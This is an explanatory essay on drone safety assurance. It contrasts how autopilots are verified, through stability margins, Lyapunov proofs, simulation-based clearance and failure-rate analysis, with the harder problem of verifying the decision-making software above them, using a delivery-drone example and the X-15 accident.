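# Why control-system assurance does not carry over to the decision-making software of drones

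## Autopilots, decision-making software and the case for treating them differently

Some drones, or uncrewed aircraft, have a person on the ground steering them by hand. Others fly beyond anyone's sight, and software does most of what a pilot would do. That software has roughly two parts. The autopilot is feedback control software that holds the aircraft's attitude (its tilt and heading), speed and position at commanded values. The decision layer above it chooses goals and routes and responds to unexpected events, for instance by giving up on a delivery.

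Engineers have long experience of checking autopilots. In *Formal verification of small and micro UAS*, a 2015 talk on uncrewed aircraft systems, Veres called flight control the most studied problem in aircraft safety and the focus of crewed aircraft design for six decades. The decision-making layer above the autopilot has no such history, because human pilots made the decisions for most of that time. In *Safety standards for autonomous drones* (April 2017), Owen McAree gave the UK drone industry a short list of reasons to doubt that the methods that work for the autopilot also work for this layer.

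### From sensors to decisions

The *Controller Diagrams* of PX4, an open-source autopilot, show the whole control path for a multicopter, a drone with several rotors. Software first corrects the gyroscope readings for calibration and bias and filters out noise. A state estimator then combines them with data from other sensors, such as satellite positioning, to estimate the aircraft's position, velocity and tilt.

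The control loops come next. Each loop compares a commanded value with the estimated one and issues a command that should reduce the difference. PX4 nests four of these loops, and the output of each is the command for the loop inside it.

| Loop, outermost first | What it compares | What it passes inward |
|---|---|---|
| Position | commanded and estimated position | a velocity |
| Velocity | commanded and estimated velocity | an acceleration, which PX4 converts into a thrust and an attitude |
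| Attitude | commanded and estimated attitude | a rate of rotation |
| Rate | commanded and estimated rotation | a turning demand, which PX4 shares out among the motors |

The position loop is the simplest. It multiplies the error by a constant, the gain:

$$v_{\text{cmd}} = K\,(p_{\text{cmd}} - \hat{p})$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the estimated position and $K$ is the gain. With a gain of 1 per second, a drone three metres from its target position gets a command to move back at three metres per second, up to a fixed speed limit. The velocity loop adds two more terms, one for the error that has built up over time and one for how fast the error is changing.

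The conversion to thrust even includes a small priority rule. When the motors cannot supply all the thrust requested, PX4 allocates vertical thrust first, and horizontal thrust gets at most $\sqrt{T_{\max}^2 - T_z^2}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the thrust limit and $T_z$ the vertical component. So the drone loses some sideways accuracy to keep its height. This is a choice of a sort, but an engineer made it in advance and wrote it down as a formula.

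Other choices cannot be made by adjusting an input until the output is right. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a ruptured fuel line, where the system must notice the rupture and switch valves to bring another line into use. Its design therefore leaves the tight sense-and-react loops to the control system and gives long-term goals to a rational agent, a program that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The agent receives simple facts, such as "the battery has fallen below the return level", and sends down instructions such as "go to this point", "hold here" or "land".

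Dividing the software into two layers is a simplification. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, puts a guidance layer between them. The mission level picks goals, guidance turns them into trajectories and reports back on whether the task is feasible, and feedback control follows the trajectory. The paper compares the three to a general, a lieutenant and a private. It also acknowledges that the field has no agreed way to define the layers or pinpoint where in them a decision happens. Here, choosing a route counts as the decision layer's job and flying it as the autopilot's.

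The layers also tend to use different mathematics. Differential equations describe the inner loops, while logic usually describes mode switching, so a proof method that suits one may not suit the other.

### A drone over an occupied landing site

Suppose a delivery drone arrives over a customer's driveway with six minutes of usable charge and finds a van parked on the landing site. Its base is four minutes away, and a backup site is one and a half minutes away. The drone can wait for the van to leave, divert to the backup site, return to base, or land somewhere else nearby.

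The longer the drone hovers, the fewer options it has. After two minutes it can no longer reach the base. After four and a half minutes it can no longer reach the backup site either, and it has to land wherever there is room. The autopilot can fly any of the four options with the same accuracy, whether or not it is a good choice.

Commercial operators already deal with versions of this. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* describes drones that can abort a delivery and return, or make a slow "contingency landing" aimed at places less likely to have people or traffic, such as trees or fields. According to heise online's *Amazon Prime Air*, Amazon's drones stop and hover, then use cameras and radar to search for a spot free of people, animals and objects. Zipline's *What happens after a drone delivery is aborted* lists trees, vehicles and overhead lines in the landing zone among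 the reasons its onboard safety system calls off a delivery.

Simple rules can cover part of the problem. In the most common set-up in PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the drone warns its operator at one battery level, returns at a lower one and lands immediately at the lowest. A separate rule starts the return when the estimated flight time left is only just enough to get home. Most of these responses begin with a short hold so that the operator can step in. If several are triggered at once, the drone takes the most severe action, and landing ranks as more severe than returning.

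The flight-time rule would send the drone home from above the parked van at about the two-minute mark, which seems sensible. If a headwind slows the trip and the battery reaches the emergency level on the way, the drone lands where it is. The battery rules don't account for what is below the drone, so it would land on a road just as it would in an empty field.

### Assurance and its neighbours

The AIAA paper distinguishes between several words that people use interchangeably for checking such a system. The differences are easy to see in the battery rules.

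Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. If the specification calls for an immediate landing at the emergency level, software that always lands the drone immediately at that level passes. Validation means checking that the system is suitable for its intended use. The same software fails validation if it lands the drone on a busy road, even though it followed the specification exactly.

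Certification is a decision by the proper authority that the system complies with the applicable rules and standards. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) stresses that this is a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Assurance, the broadest of the four terms, is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety, before and during use. Proofs, test results, failure statistics and flight records can all contribute to it.

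### Autonomy without learning, and learning without autonomy

"Autonomy" is harder to define than any of these terms. The AIAA task force thought it probably impossible to discuss the subject without arguing about the definition, and settled on a system that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority" with little or no outside control. In the institute's magazine, Aerospace America, members of an AIAA working group distinguish autonomy from automation and machine learning. Automation executes a defined task, while an autonomous system has authority to choose and act towards a goal within set bounds. Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers fit a model's behaviour to data instead of specifying every rule.

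On those definitions, the PX4 battery rules look more like automation, since somebody fixed each trigger and response before take-off. A program with authority to weigh waiting against diverting, and to act on the result, is autonomous even if it consists entirely of handwritten rules. The agents that Dennis and colleagues study are programs of this kind. A programmer supplies their plans, and no part of them needs training data.

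A drone with a learned component but no autonomy is just as ordinary. A neural network might classify the camera image as "site occupied" and send that result to a remote operator, who then decides what to do. If the same network instead feeds a handwritten decision program, the drone as a whole becomes autonomous, although only its perception is learned.

The difference matters to the working group because it changes the assurance problem. Physical parts fail at random as they wear, so engineers track their failure rate. Ordinary software fails because of design errors rather than wear, and the failures recur whenever the triggering conditions do, so developers control how they write and test it. Neither method suits a learned model well. Its failures cluster in certain regions of its inputs, which an hourly failure rate does not identify, and nobody can trace billions of fitted parameters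 back to individual written requirements.

### McAree's contrast

McAree was at the University of Sheffield in 2017. His current staff page, the University of Liverpool's *Owen McAree*, lists a doctorate on fitting uncrewed aircraft safely into civilian airspace and later research on verifying AI-based drone control. He spoke to the Drone Industry Action Group, which its *Group objectives and forward look* (2017) calls the primary forum between government and industry for the move to autonomous flight beyond the operator's sight. The group's *Note of meeting, 27 April 2017* (2017) lists his talk under standards and records that the Civil Aviation Authority, the air traffic company NATS, Thales and Network Rail attended.

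Rearranged so that each claim about control systems stands beside its counterpart about autonomy, the slides of McAree give five premises:

1. Control systems have a limited number of architectures. Autonomy has a large number of potential configurations.
2. Engineers understand the failure modes of control systems well. What the failure modes of autonomy are is an open question.
3. That understanding has led to well-quantified performance requirements for control systems. What to require of autonomy is an open question.
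4. Control systems are straightforward to verify mathematically. How to verify the performance of autonomy is an open question.
5. Control systems are relatively straightforward to test. How to make sure that tests of autonomy cover enough is an open question.

His examples for the third premise are stability (the aircraft settles after a disturbance instead of swinging ever wider), robustness (it keeps a guaranteed property under every disturbance or modelling error within a stated bound) and fault tolerance (it keeps operating safely after a component fails).

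McAree states this position in only five slides, including the title slide, with no data or worked case. His single reference is to the work of Dennis and colleagues, for a diagram of the layers. He doesn't say outright that assurance for control systems fails to carry over to decisions, though the contrast he draws plainly implies it. On his last slide, he proposes a way forward, which is to use formal verification (mathematical proof about the software) wherever possible and probabilistic guarantees elsewhere.

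The minutes also record that he told the group systems will inevitably fail, and asked how the industry could define failure and agree on appropriate reactions and boundaries. He also thought that drones with autonomy would need continuous verification built into the system. In response, the group proposed talking to the people working on autonomous cars and setting up a small team on drone standards.

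The premises depend on one another. For control systems, knowledge of how things fail produced the numerical requirements that a proof or test checks against. If nobody can say what the drone over the van ought to do, there is little to verify. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about autonomous systems in general.

The slides do not separate decision-making itself from learned components. None of the five premises is about learned components alone, but several mix the two.

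The first is mainly about decisions. McAree names five configurations, meaning kinds of design rather than situations a drone might meet. Three need no learning: logic-based programs, reactive programs that go more or less directly from situation to response, and BDI agents, which reason from beliefs, desires and intentions. The other two are types of neural network.

The third premise concerns the decisions themselves. Whether to wait for the van or leave is as hard to specify for handwritten rules as for a trained network. Fisher and colleagues trace this difficulty to system requirements that have traditionally assumed a trained pilot will behave professionally, without spelling out what that involves. When software replaces the pilot, its expected behaviour is therefore under-specified too. Fisher and colleagues distinguish reactions (handled by the autopilot), rules (the rules of the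 air) and principles (what pilots call airmanship), and written requirements are least detailed for principles.

The second premise, about failure modes, applies to both hand-written and learned decision-making software. With either kind, a drone can wrongly decide to keep hovering even when every sensor and motor is healthy and all the code runs as its author intended. With a learned component, it is also hard to find in advance the conditions under which it performs poorly.

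Similarly, only part of the fourth premise applies to every decision layer. Someone always has to decide what to prove, and under what assumptions about the world. But an explicit program's rules can be read, and researchers have proved properties of agents that use such programs. The missing link between requirements and parameters is a problem only for learned components.

Decision-making software is hard to test, whether or not it is learned, because it must handle vans, children, dogs, gusts and a second drone in any combination. Learning adds another difficulty, because the usual measures of how much code a test has exercised reveal little about a network, whose behaviour depends far more on its fitted numbers than on branches in a program.

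Some failures come from neither the autopilot nor the decision-making software. If the perception system reports a clear site while the van is still there, the decision layer can make the best choice given that report and still land the drone on the van. Veres's scheme separates perception and situational awareness from both the autopilot and the decision-making, but McAree's two columns have no separate place for them, so an accident of this kind would be counted as a failure of autonomy whether or not the decision was at fault.

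## What stability and robustness proofs guarantee

McAree includes stability and robustness among his examples of requirements that engineers can quantify. Both have exact definitions that start from the concept of an equilibrium.

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in if nothing disturbs it, such as a drone hovering with no tilt error. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable (after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov) if a small enough push causes only a small departure. Written out, with $x$ as the distance from equilibrium, the condition is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $\delta > 0$ such that

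$$\|x(0)\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|x(t)\| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

A drone's equilibrium can be Lyapunov stable even if the drone rocks gently forever. If the rocking also dies away, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, which is what people usually mean when they say that a drone settles.

### One loop and its margins

Take the loop that holds a drone's tilt by commanding a rate of rotation. Suppose its gain is 10 per second, and that filtering, computing and motor lag delay the response by 0.05 seconds. If the inner loop delivers the commanded rate exactly, the tilt error $e$ follows

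$$\dot e(t) = -10\,e(t - 0.05).$$

Control engineers usually write the same loop as a function of frequency, $L(s) = 10e^{-0.05s}/s$. This function shows how much an oscillation grows or shrinks, and how far it lags, after one trip round the loop. Because the loop subtracts the returning signal, an oscillation that comes back half a cycle (180 degrees) late reinforces itself. If it also comes back at full size, it never dies out.

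The crossover frequency, at which an oscillation comes back around the loop at full size, is 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 oscillations a second. At that frequency, the $1/s$ term adds 90 degrees of lag and the delay adds 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The phase margin is the roughly 61 degrees left before the lag reaches 180. An oscillation at this frequency moves through 61 degrees in 0.107 seconds, so the loop stays stable if the extra delay is shorter than that. Engineers call this limit the delay margin.

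The lag reaches 180 degrees at 31.4 radians per second, where the oscillation comes back at 0.318 of its size. The gain could therefore rise by a factor of 3.14 before the loop became unstable. This gain margin is $20\log_{10}3.14$, or about 9.9 dB.

| Margin | Worked loop | Where the loop becomes unstable | Customary minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 9.9 dB | gain of 31.4 per second instead of 10 | 6 dB |
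| Phase | 61° | 180° of lag at crossover | 45° |
| Delay | 0.107 s | total delay of 0.157 s instead of 0.05 s | none in the same table |

The customary minimum stability margins come from MIL-F-9490D, a US Air Force specification for piloted aircraft. *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D* (Townsend and Raymond, 1975) gives the full table. At normal operating speeds, the minimums are a 6 dB gain margin and a 45-degree phase margin for oscillations between 0.06 cycles per second and the lowest frequency at which the airframe bends. Above that frequency they rise to 8 dB and 60 degrees, because models of the aircraft are less accurate there. The Air Force accepted lower minimums at the aircraft's limit speed.

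Townsend and Raymond explain that these particular numbers lie in the range used on earlier successful aircraft. No theory produces them. For stationary aircraft, they cite one source that recommends a margin of 6 dB and another that recommends 12 dB. The loop in the worked example would not meet the 12 dB recommendation. The margins leave room for modelling errors, manufacturing tolerances, wear, bad maintenance and unexpected problems. For example, when Boeing first installed one autopilot in a B-52, the control column began to swing 4.2 times a second during ground tests, and the swings grew until the autopilot disconnected itself. Engineers fixed the problem by reducing the gain near that frequency and moving a force sensor.

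The numbers date from 1975, but the approach is still in use. The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) ended the specification's use for new designs and referred designers to a standard from SAE, an engineering society. SAE also publishes a corresponding guide for military uncrewed aircraft.

A margin covers one change at a time. The worked loop is stable exactly when its gain multiplied by its total delay is less than $\pi/2$, about 1.57. Doubling either the gain or the delay raises the product from 0.5 to 1, and the loop stays stable. Doubling both raises it to 2 and the drone tumbles, even though each change is well inside its own margin.

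### How one proof covers infinitely many states

Leave the delay out for a moment, so that $\dot e = -10e$, and define $V = e^2$. Then

$$\dot V = 2e\dot e = -20e^2,$$

which is negative for every error except zero. $V$ works like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is positive everywhere except at the bottom, and it always falls, so the error has to shrink. A function of this kind is a Lyapunov function. That single line of algebra covers a tilt error of 1 degree, 1.001 degrees and every value in between, with no need to simulate any of them. (With the delay back in, $V$ has to take account of the recent past as well as the present error, but the idea is the same.)

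A real multirotor rotates about three axes, and its mass distribution is not known exactly. In *Verification framework for control theory of aircraft*, Jasim and Veres (2023) proved stability for an attitude controller for such a vehicle. The state has six components, an angular error and its rate of change on each axis. The Lyapunov function $V$ is a weighted sum of squares and products of these components. They checked the derivation in Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a step only if it follows logically from earlier ones. Isabelle couldn't handle the whole argument at once, so they broke it into short lemmas. The final theorem is that $V$ falls whenever the error is not zero, and that the error goes to zero over time.

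The theorem assumes that the commanded angular acceleration, the disturbance torque and the mismatch between the real and estimated mass distribution all stay below stated bounds. It is a robustness result because it covers every disturbance within those bounds, including ones nobody has thought to simulate.

The proof does not cover disturbances larger than those it assumes. In a simulation by Jasim and Veres, a strong, continuous gust overwhelmed the controller. The theorem is still correct in that case, but the drone could crash. The proof also does not cover mistakes in the code that implements the control law or errors in the sensor readings, which need separate checks.

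Proofs like this one start from four things:

- a reference to return to (the commanded attitude);
- a model of the dynamics (the equations of a rotating body);
- a measure of how large a disturbance is (torque);
- a bound on that size.

### The same requirements above the parked van

The delivery drone from the earlier example has six minutes of charge left, and there is a van on its landing site. Its base is four minutes away, and its backup site is one and a half minutes away.

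It is hard to say what the reference would be for a decision such as whether to wait. A drone that has wrongly chosen to wait is not a measurable distance from the right choice, and nothing in the mathematics corrects it. A designer can instead protect another quantity, such as the charge left after a flight to the backup site. This reserve starts at four and a half minutes and falls by a minute for every minute of hovering. If the drone always leaves when the reserve reaches 30 seconds, it provably reaches the backup site, provided that the flight takes no more than 30 seconds longer than estimated. This is a useful guarantee about a decision, but it covers only the drone's arrival, and a parked vehicle may block the backup site too.

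The second requirement is a model. Physics describes how the drone rotates, but nobody has an equation for when the van's driver will come back. Delivery records could show how long vans usually stay, but that would support only a claim about average outcomes, which is weaker than one that holds in every case.

Measuring the size of a disturbance is harder for software that makes decisions from camera images. Twice the torque disturbs a drone roughly twice as much, but the size of a change in an image has little to do with its importance. A child stepping out from behind a van changes a few pixels and should stop a landing, while the shadow of a cloud changes nearly all of them and shouldn't affect the decision.

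Bounds are the easiest of the four to carry over, because operators can partly choose them. Weiser's *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* describes how HAP-ALPHA, a solar-powered uncrewed aircraft from the German Aerospace Center, was checked. Weiser halved the standard gust speed for low altitudes, in part because the aircraft will fly only under close weather surveillance. A delivery company could likewise accept only fenced landing sites. Such restrictions are part of the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. They reduce the number of situations to consider, but someone still has to list what can happen under those conditions.

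Small errors also affect control loops and decision rules differently. In the example control loop, an error of 0.1 degrees in the estimated tilt changes the commanded rotation by 1 degree per second, and a smaller error changes it by less. But suppose a rule sends the drone to its base if it has at least four minutes of flight time left, and to a backup site otherwise. A two-second change in the estimate, from 4:01 to 3:59, then changes the destination. Better estimates don't remove this jump, because any rule that sometimes picks one site and sometimes the other must switch somewhere, and the drone can't usefully fly to a point halfway between them.

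Whether the jump matters depends on where the boundary is. At four minutes it is dangerous, because a drone that picks the base with slightly too little charge will come down on the way. If the designer moves the boundary to five minutes, a drone just above or just below it can reach either site, and a small error in the estimate does no harm. So the instability of the choice is not a decisive objection in itself. It becomes a problem when the decision changes close to the edge of what is safe and there is no reserve to move it away. Extra charge is an obvious reserve, but it is much less clear what the reserve would be for a judgement such as "the site looks empty".

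The autopilot's proof remains true in all of these cases. If a crane now stands on the route to the base, the drone can follow the route with a shrinking tracking error and still hit the crane.

### Switching between stable loops

Decisions can also break the stability proof itself. Suppose that the decision layer can choose between two controllers, perhaps one tuned for hovering and one for fast flight. With two error variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, let the resulting motions be $\dot x = A_1x$ and $\dot x = A_2x$, where

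$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}-0.1&1\\-10&-0.1\end{bmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{bmatrix}-0.1&10\\-1&-0.1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each controller has a valid stability proof, and with either one alone, the errors spiral in to zero. But the two spirals are stretched in different directions. If the errors start at $(1, 0)$ under the first controller, they are about $(0, -3)$ half a second later. The first controller would bring them back to zero if it stayed in use, but if the software switches to the second at that moment, they are about $(-9, 0)$ after another half-second. If the software keeps switching whenever one of the errors passes through zero, the error triples every half-second and the drone goes out of control.

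Waiting between switches cures this. The first controller has the Lyapunov function $V_1 = 10x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and the second has $V_2 = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$. Each falls at a rate of 0.2 per second while its own controller is running. At a switch, the new function can be up to ten times as large as the old one. If the software waits $T$ seconds between switches, the net factor from one switch to the next is at most $10e^{-0.2T}$. This is below 1 when

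$$T > \frac{\ln 10}{0.2} \approx 11.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

The general form is $T > \ln\nu/\gamma$, where $T$ is the waiting time between switches, $\nu$ is the largest jump and $\gamma$ is the rate of decay. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply this condition to the average waiting time, so a few quick switches are allowed if others are slow. In their two-controller example, $\nu$ is 2.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.609, which gives 1.30 seconds. They report the stability boundary from their simulation as 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. The 1.2 figure fits the theorem, but 1.35 doesn't quite, since everything above 1.30 should be stable, though they only estimated the constants.

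A minimum waiting time between switches can stop a drone from responding to an emergency. If the wait is 11.5 seconds and a child runs onto the landing site one second after a switch, the drone cannot change controllers for another 10.5 seconds. Engineers can sometimes avoid the wait by designing all the controllers around one shared Lyapunov function, which makes any pattern of switching stable. They can also separate the switching thresholds, which is known as hysteresis. The drone might switch to one controller when a score rises above $h$ and back only when it falls below $-h$. Eslami and Yu show that if the score can change by at most $M$ per second, at least $2h/M$ seconds must pass between switches.

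Rapid switching between decisions can make a flight fail even with a single controller. If the estimated flight time fluctuates around the four-minute threshold, the drone may set off for the base, turn towards the backup site, and then turn back again. This drains the battery even though every turn is smooth and stable.

### Controllers that learn or adjust themselves

None of this rules out a stability proof for a neural network. Take a system that runs away from zero by itself, $\dot x = x + u$, and control it with a network of one neuron, $u = -2\tanh(x)$. Using $V = x^2$ again,

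$$\dot V = 2x\,(x - 2\tanh x).$$

This is negative for nonzero $x$ between about $-1.915$ and $1.915$. Inside that region, the network always brings the system back to zero. Outside it, the neuron has reached its maximum output and the system escapes. The proof therefore covers only this region, so the region's size matters as much as the proof.

For a larger network, engineers can train a second network as the Lyapunov function, then have a program check that its value falls throughout a chosen region. This check quickly becomes harder as the number of state variables grows. If a checker cut each variable's range into 100 pieces, a pendulum with two variables would need ten thousand boxes, and a drone model with twelve would need $10^{24}$. Practical checkers need fewer boxes because they bound the network's output over large boxes and split them only where necessary. The growth is still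 a serious obstacle, especially for a network that reads a camera image, which has thousands of inputs.

Eslami and Yu point to recent work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, that uses Lyapunov functions in this way. It also uses barrier functions, which show that a system never leaves a safe set. So the lack of readable rules in a network does not by itself prevent a proof. What these proofs establish is that a system returns to a given reference or stays inside a given set. Someone else has to supply the reference or the set. (A network that picks manoeuvres raises a different verification problem, because its output is a choice.)

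The framework of Eslami and Yu goes further and brings decisions into the loop. They treat an AI agent as software with authority to change the control system while it runs, in five levels. A system at the lowest level has a fixed controller. Higher levels add the power to adjust its parameters, to select among controllers, to rearrange the components and finally to revise the goals. Their main theorem puts all of these into one budget:

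$$C_{\text{adjust}} + C_{\text{goals}} + C_{\text{delay}} + \frac{\ln\nu_1}{T_1} + \frac{\ln\nu_2}{T_2} < \gamma.$$

The right side, $\gamma$, is the rate at which errors would decay if the agent changed nothing. The first three terms represent the destabilizing effects of adjusting parameters, revising goals and delay, and they grow with the speed of the changes and the length of the delay. The two fractions represent the effects of switching controllers and rearranging components, and each gets smaller as the average wait $T$ between changes gets longer. In the stable simulation, the terms added up to 0.392, below the decay rate of 0.609. In the unstable one, with much faster adjustment and switching, they added up to 5.27, and the errors grew without limit.

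This challenges the idea that control theory does not apply to decision-making. An engineer could use the budget to limit how often a decision layer may intervene and to account for its computation time. For example, the worked tilt loop can tolerate only 0.107 seconds of extra delay, so a program that takes a second to answer could not run inside it.

The theorem proves that the errors, the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters and its continuously changing goal variables all converge to a fixed point. But an agent that settles on landing in a busy road meets this condition just as well as one that settles on an empty field. The simulations also have only two physical state variables. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants in the budget may be hard to bound for a large language model, and they leave misunderstood instructions for later work.

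### Flight-control clearance by search and simulation

McAree called control systems straightforward to verify mathematically. That is true of the worked loop but somewhat understates the difficulty for a whole aircraft. Before test flights of a new design, engineers go through a process called clearance, which *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) describes for European fighter aircraft. They mainly have to establish the combinations of speed, altitude and angle to the airflow at which the aircraft is safe to fly, for every load it may carry and every uncertainty in the model.

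An aircraft needs a stability margin as well as proven stability, although the rules permit some instability if it develops slowly enough. Selier and colleagues say that the required margins are based on practical experience, and that a small violation does not necessarily lead to a flight restriction.

A study compared five newer methods with the usual practice of checking a grid of points. One of them, μ-analysis, can clear a whole continuous region in a single test, much as a Lyapunov proof does, but it works mainly on simplified linear models and tends to be too cautious. Industry specialists preferred to have an optimisation program search for the worst case, since that works on nearly any model and criterion, although the search may miss it.

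HAP-ALPHA went through a process of this kind. After several kinds of automated simulation test, Weiser searched for combinations of eleven quantities that would push the aircraft past any of six limits. The quantities included altitude, airspeed, the length and direction of a gust, the centre of gravity, and errors of up to 15% in the aerodynamic data. The search found cases that broke three of the limits. In one, a gust produced a load of 2.39 g against a limit of 2 g, and others broke the maximum and minimum speed limits.

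He then ran 3,000 Monte Carlo simulations, which draw conditions at random, for each of the three bad cases and another 3,000 for the normal aircraft. None produced worse values than the search had found. He chose 3,000 to show that the probability of failure is below one in a thousand. If it were exactly one in a thousand, 3,000 runs in a row without a failure would happen only about 5% of the time. The one-in-a-thousand figure is per encounter with a severe gust, not per flight hour.

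The excessive load depended on the gust and the flight condition, and hardly at all on errors in the aerodynamic data. Retuning the controller was therefore unlikely to help, and Weiser concluded that the operators should restrict the gusts in which the aircraft may fly.

So even for an autopilot, much of the evidence comes from search and sampling. This makes it less different from decision-making software, since a program could also search for the van position, wind and battery level that lead to the worst landing. The autopilot still has an advantage because engineers could write down HAP-ALPHA's eleven quantities with a range for each, and they knew that 2.39 g was too much.

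### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from the bottom of the atmosphere almost to its top. Control surfaces that work well in thick air have very little effect in thin air, so a fixed gain would rarely be right. One X-15 had an adaptive controller that adjusted its own gain in flight.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then kept the oscillation small. In effect, it used up its gain margin by design instead of keeping a 6 dB margin. The aircraft therefore responded in nearly the same way at almost all flight conditions where its control surfaces worked, and designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data.

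The system flew 65 times, and NASA rated its reliability as high. Pilots generally did not notice electronic failures, partly because the system had redundant components. But the programme also showed that pilot commands and stray signals could make the system lower its gain at the wrong moment. The gain could also rise past the point of instability, and then looseness in the mechanical parts and saturation in the electronics led to growing motions.

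On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 to 266,000 feet. NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* reports that an electrical disturbance during the climb made the aircraft harder to control, its heading drifted, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive. As the air thickened, the adaptive controller set off an oscillation in pitch. The aircraft was lost and Adams died.

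Accounts differ on how much to blame the controller for the X-15 crash. Edwards Air Force Base's photo caption *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the start of the accident to an electrical fault in an onboard experiment and describes the controller as a contributor. The second account fits the sequence of events better, because the aircraft was in trouble before the oscillation began. The caption's wording still illustrates how a stable controller can lack robustness.

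Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, found the accident to be the only loss of crew up to that time on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a detailed simulation and used modern theory to design an adaptive controller with a proof of correctness. Such a proof can cover the thin air and the changing gain, but it covers an electrical fault in an experiment only if the designer thought to include one in the model.

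## Fault tolerance and failure rates

A stability proof does not usually cover broken parts, such as the faulty experiment aboard Adams's X-15. Engineers estimate how often each part fails, then design the system so that one failure does not end the flight. This property, fault tolerance, is the last of McAree's three examples of measurable requirements.

These methods suit random failures, such as a worn motor bearing or a cracked solder joint. Nobody can predict when a particular bearing will go, but records from thousands of bearings give a rate per flight hour. If that rate is a constant $\lambda$, the chance of a failure within $t$ hours is

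$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t \quad \text{when } \lambda t \text{ is small.}$$

A part with a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour has a one in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. The rate stays roughly constant only in the middle of a part's life, after manufacturing defects have shown up and before wear sets in. Operators have to replace parts on schedule to keep the rate valid.

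### Building a rate for a whole aircraft

In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list a system's components, the ways each can fail, and how likely and how serious each failure would be. Freeman (2014), in *Reliability Assessment for Low-cost Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, did this for a small uncrewed aeroplane called Ibis, using broad categories of likelihood and severity. He paid particular attention to the control surfaces, the hinged panels that steer the aircraft, because the loss of one can make the aircraft uncontrollable. His remedy was to split the surfaces and give each half its own actuator.

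A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its causes. Suppose a drone has four motors, a battery and two flight computers, and each of these seven parts fails at $10^{-5}$ per hour. Losing the battery or any one motor brings the drone down, while losing the computers takes two failures. The probabilities of alternative causes add (nearly enough, when they are small), and the probabilities of independent failures that must occur together multiply. For a one-hour flight,

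$$P \approx 4\times10^{-5} + 10^{-5} + (10^{-5})^2 \approx 5\times10^{-5},$$

or one crash in 20,000 hours. A third computer would be a waste of money, since the computers contribute almost nothing to the total. Six motors, with software that can fly on any five, would cut the motors' share from $4\times10^{-5}$ to about $1.5\times10^{-9}$ and leave the battery as the main problem.

Large aircraft have to be far more reliable than this. Belcastro's *Validation and Verification of Future Integrated Safety-Critical Systems Operating under Off-Nominal Conditions* reproduces the US rule as it stood in 2010. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable", which in practice meant a probability of $10^{-9}$ or less. Hu and Seiler's *Certification Analysis for a Model-Based UAV Fault Detection System* gives the requirement for flight control electronics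 as at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

European guidance on the equivalent rule bases the number on the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or $10^{-7}$ per flight hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. One aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300,000 years to reach a billion hours, so engineers cannot observe such a rate and have to calculate it.

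Small drones often have looser targets, because they carry nobody and may fly over few people. The risk assessment method of JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, sets a target of no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. If a drone falling on farmland had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, it could go out of control once every thousand flight hours and still meet the target.

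Drones also have less room for backup components. Freeman notes that the Boeing 777 has three of everything in its flight control hardware, including computers, electrical supply and hydraulics. A two-kilogram drone cannot carry that much equipment.

### When the spare fails too

Two channels that each fail at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour will both fail in a one-hour flight with probability $10^{-10}$, as long as the failures are independent and both channels worked at take-off. If a dead channel goes unnoticed until an inspection every 100 hours, the probability that both fail between inspections is $(10^{-3})^2 = 10^{-6}$. This averages $10^{-8}$ per hour, a hundred times the rate with a check before every one-hour flight.

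Shared causes do even more damage. Suppose that 1% of failures hit both channels at once, perhaps because they share a power supply or sit in the same overheated compartment. Then

$$P \approx 0.01\times10^{-5} + (0.99\times10^{-5})^2 \approx 10^{-7}.$$

Because 1% of failures are shared, a double failure is a thousand times more likely. To get back to $10^{-9}$, the designers would have to reduce the shared portion to about one failure in ten thousand.

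If both channels run identical software on the same inputs, they share 100% of the failures caused by design errors (also called systematic faults), so the second copy does not protect against them.

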